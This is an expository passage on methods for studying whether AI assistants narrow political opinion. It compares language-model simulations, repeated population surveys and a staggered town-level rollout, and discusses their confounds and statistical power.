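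Simulations can follow an argument from person to person, as Grisold and Schneider did with groups of language models. Their overall results were similar when different models played the people, but this shows only that the models behave alike, and real people may behave differently.

Population surveys can record the combined result. Asking large random samples the same questions every few months would show whether the variety of opinion within each party is falling and whether reasons are disappearing from public debate. These surveys can't easily identify the cause, because elections, wars and television change opinions too. Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this, since people who choose to use an assistant differ from those who don't, and non-users may have picked up its arguments second-hand.

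A staggered rollout comes closer to an experiment. Suppose a company plans to change how its assistant answers political questions, and introduces the change in 20 randomly chosen towns six months before 20 others. Researchers survey 300 people in every town, whether or not they use the assistant, so differences between the early and late towns include effects that spread through conversation. If the company gives the new version to only half the users in each early town, researchers can use the other half's answers to measure how much of the effect reached people indirectly.

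The comparison is now between towns, and 40 is a small sample. If the variance of opinion in a town drifts by about 10 percent over six months for unrelated reasons, this design could detect a fall of about 11 percent with 12,000 respondents. Surveying more people per town would help only a little, because the drift would remain. The comparison also ends when the late towns get the change, so it would miss effects that take years to build up. Most assistants are already available everywhere, so a rollout can test a new version or feature but not the arrival of assistants themselves.
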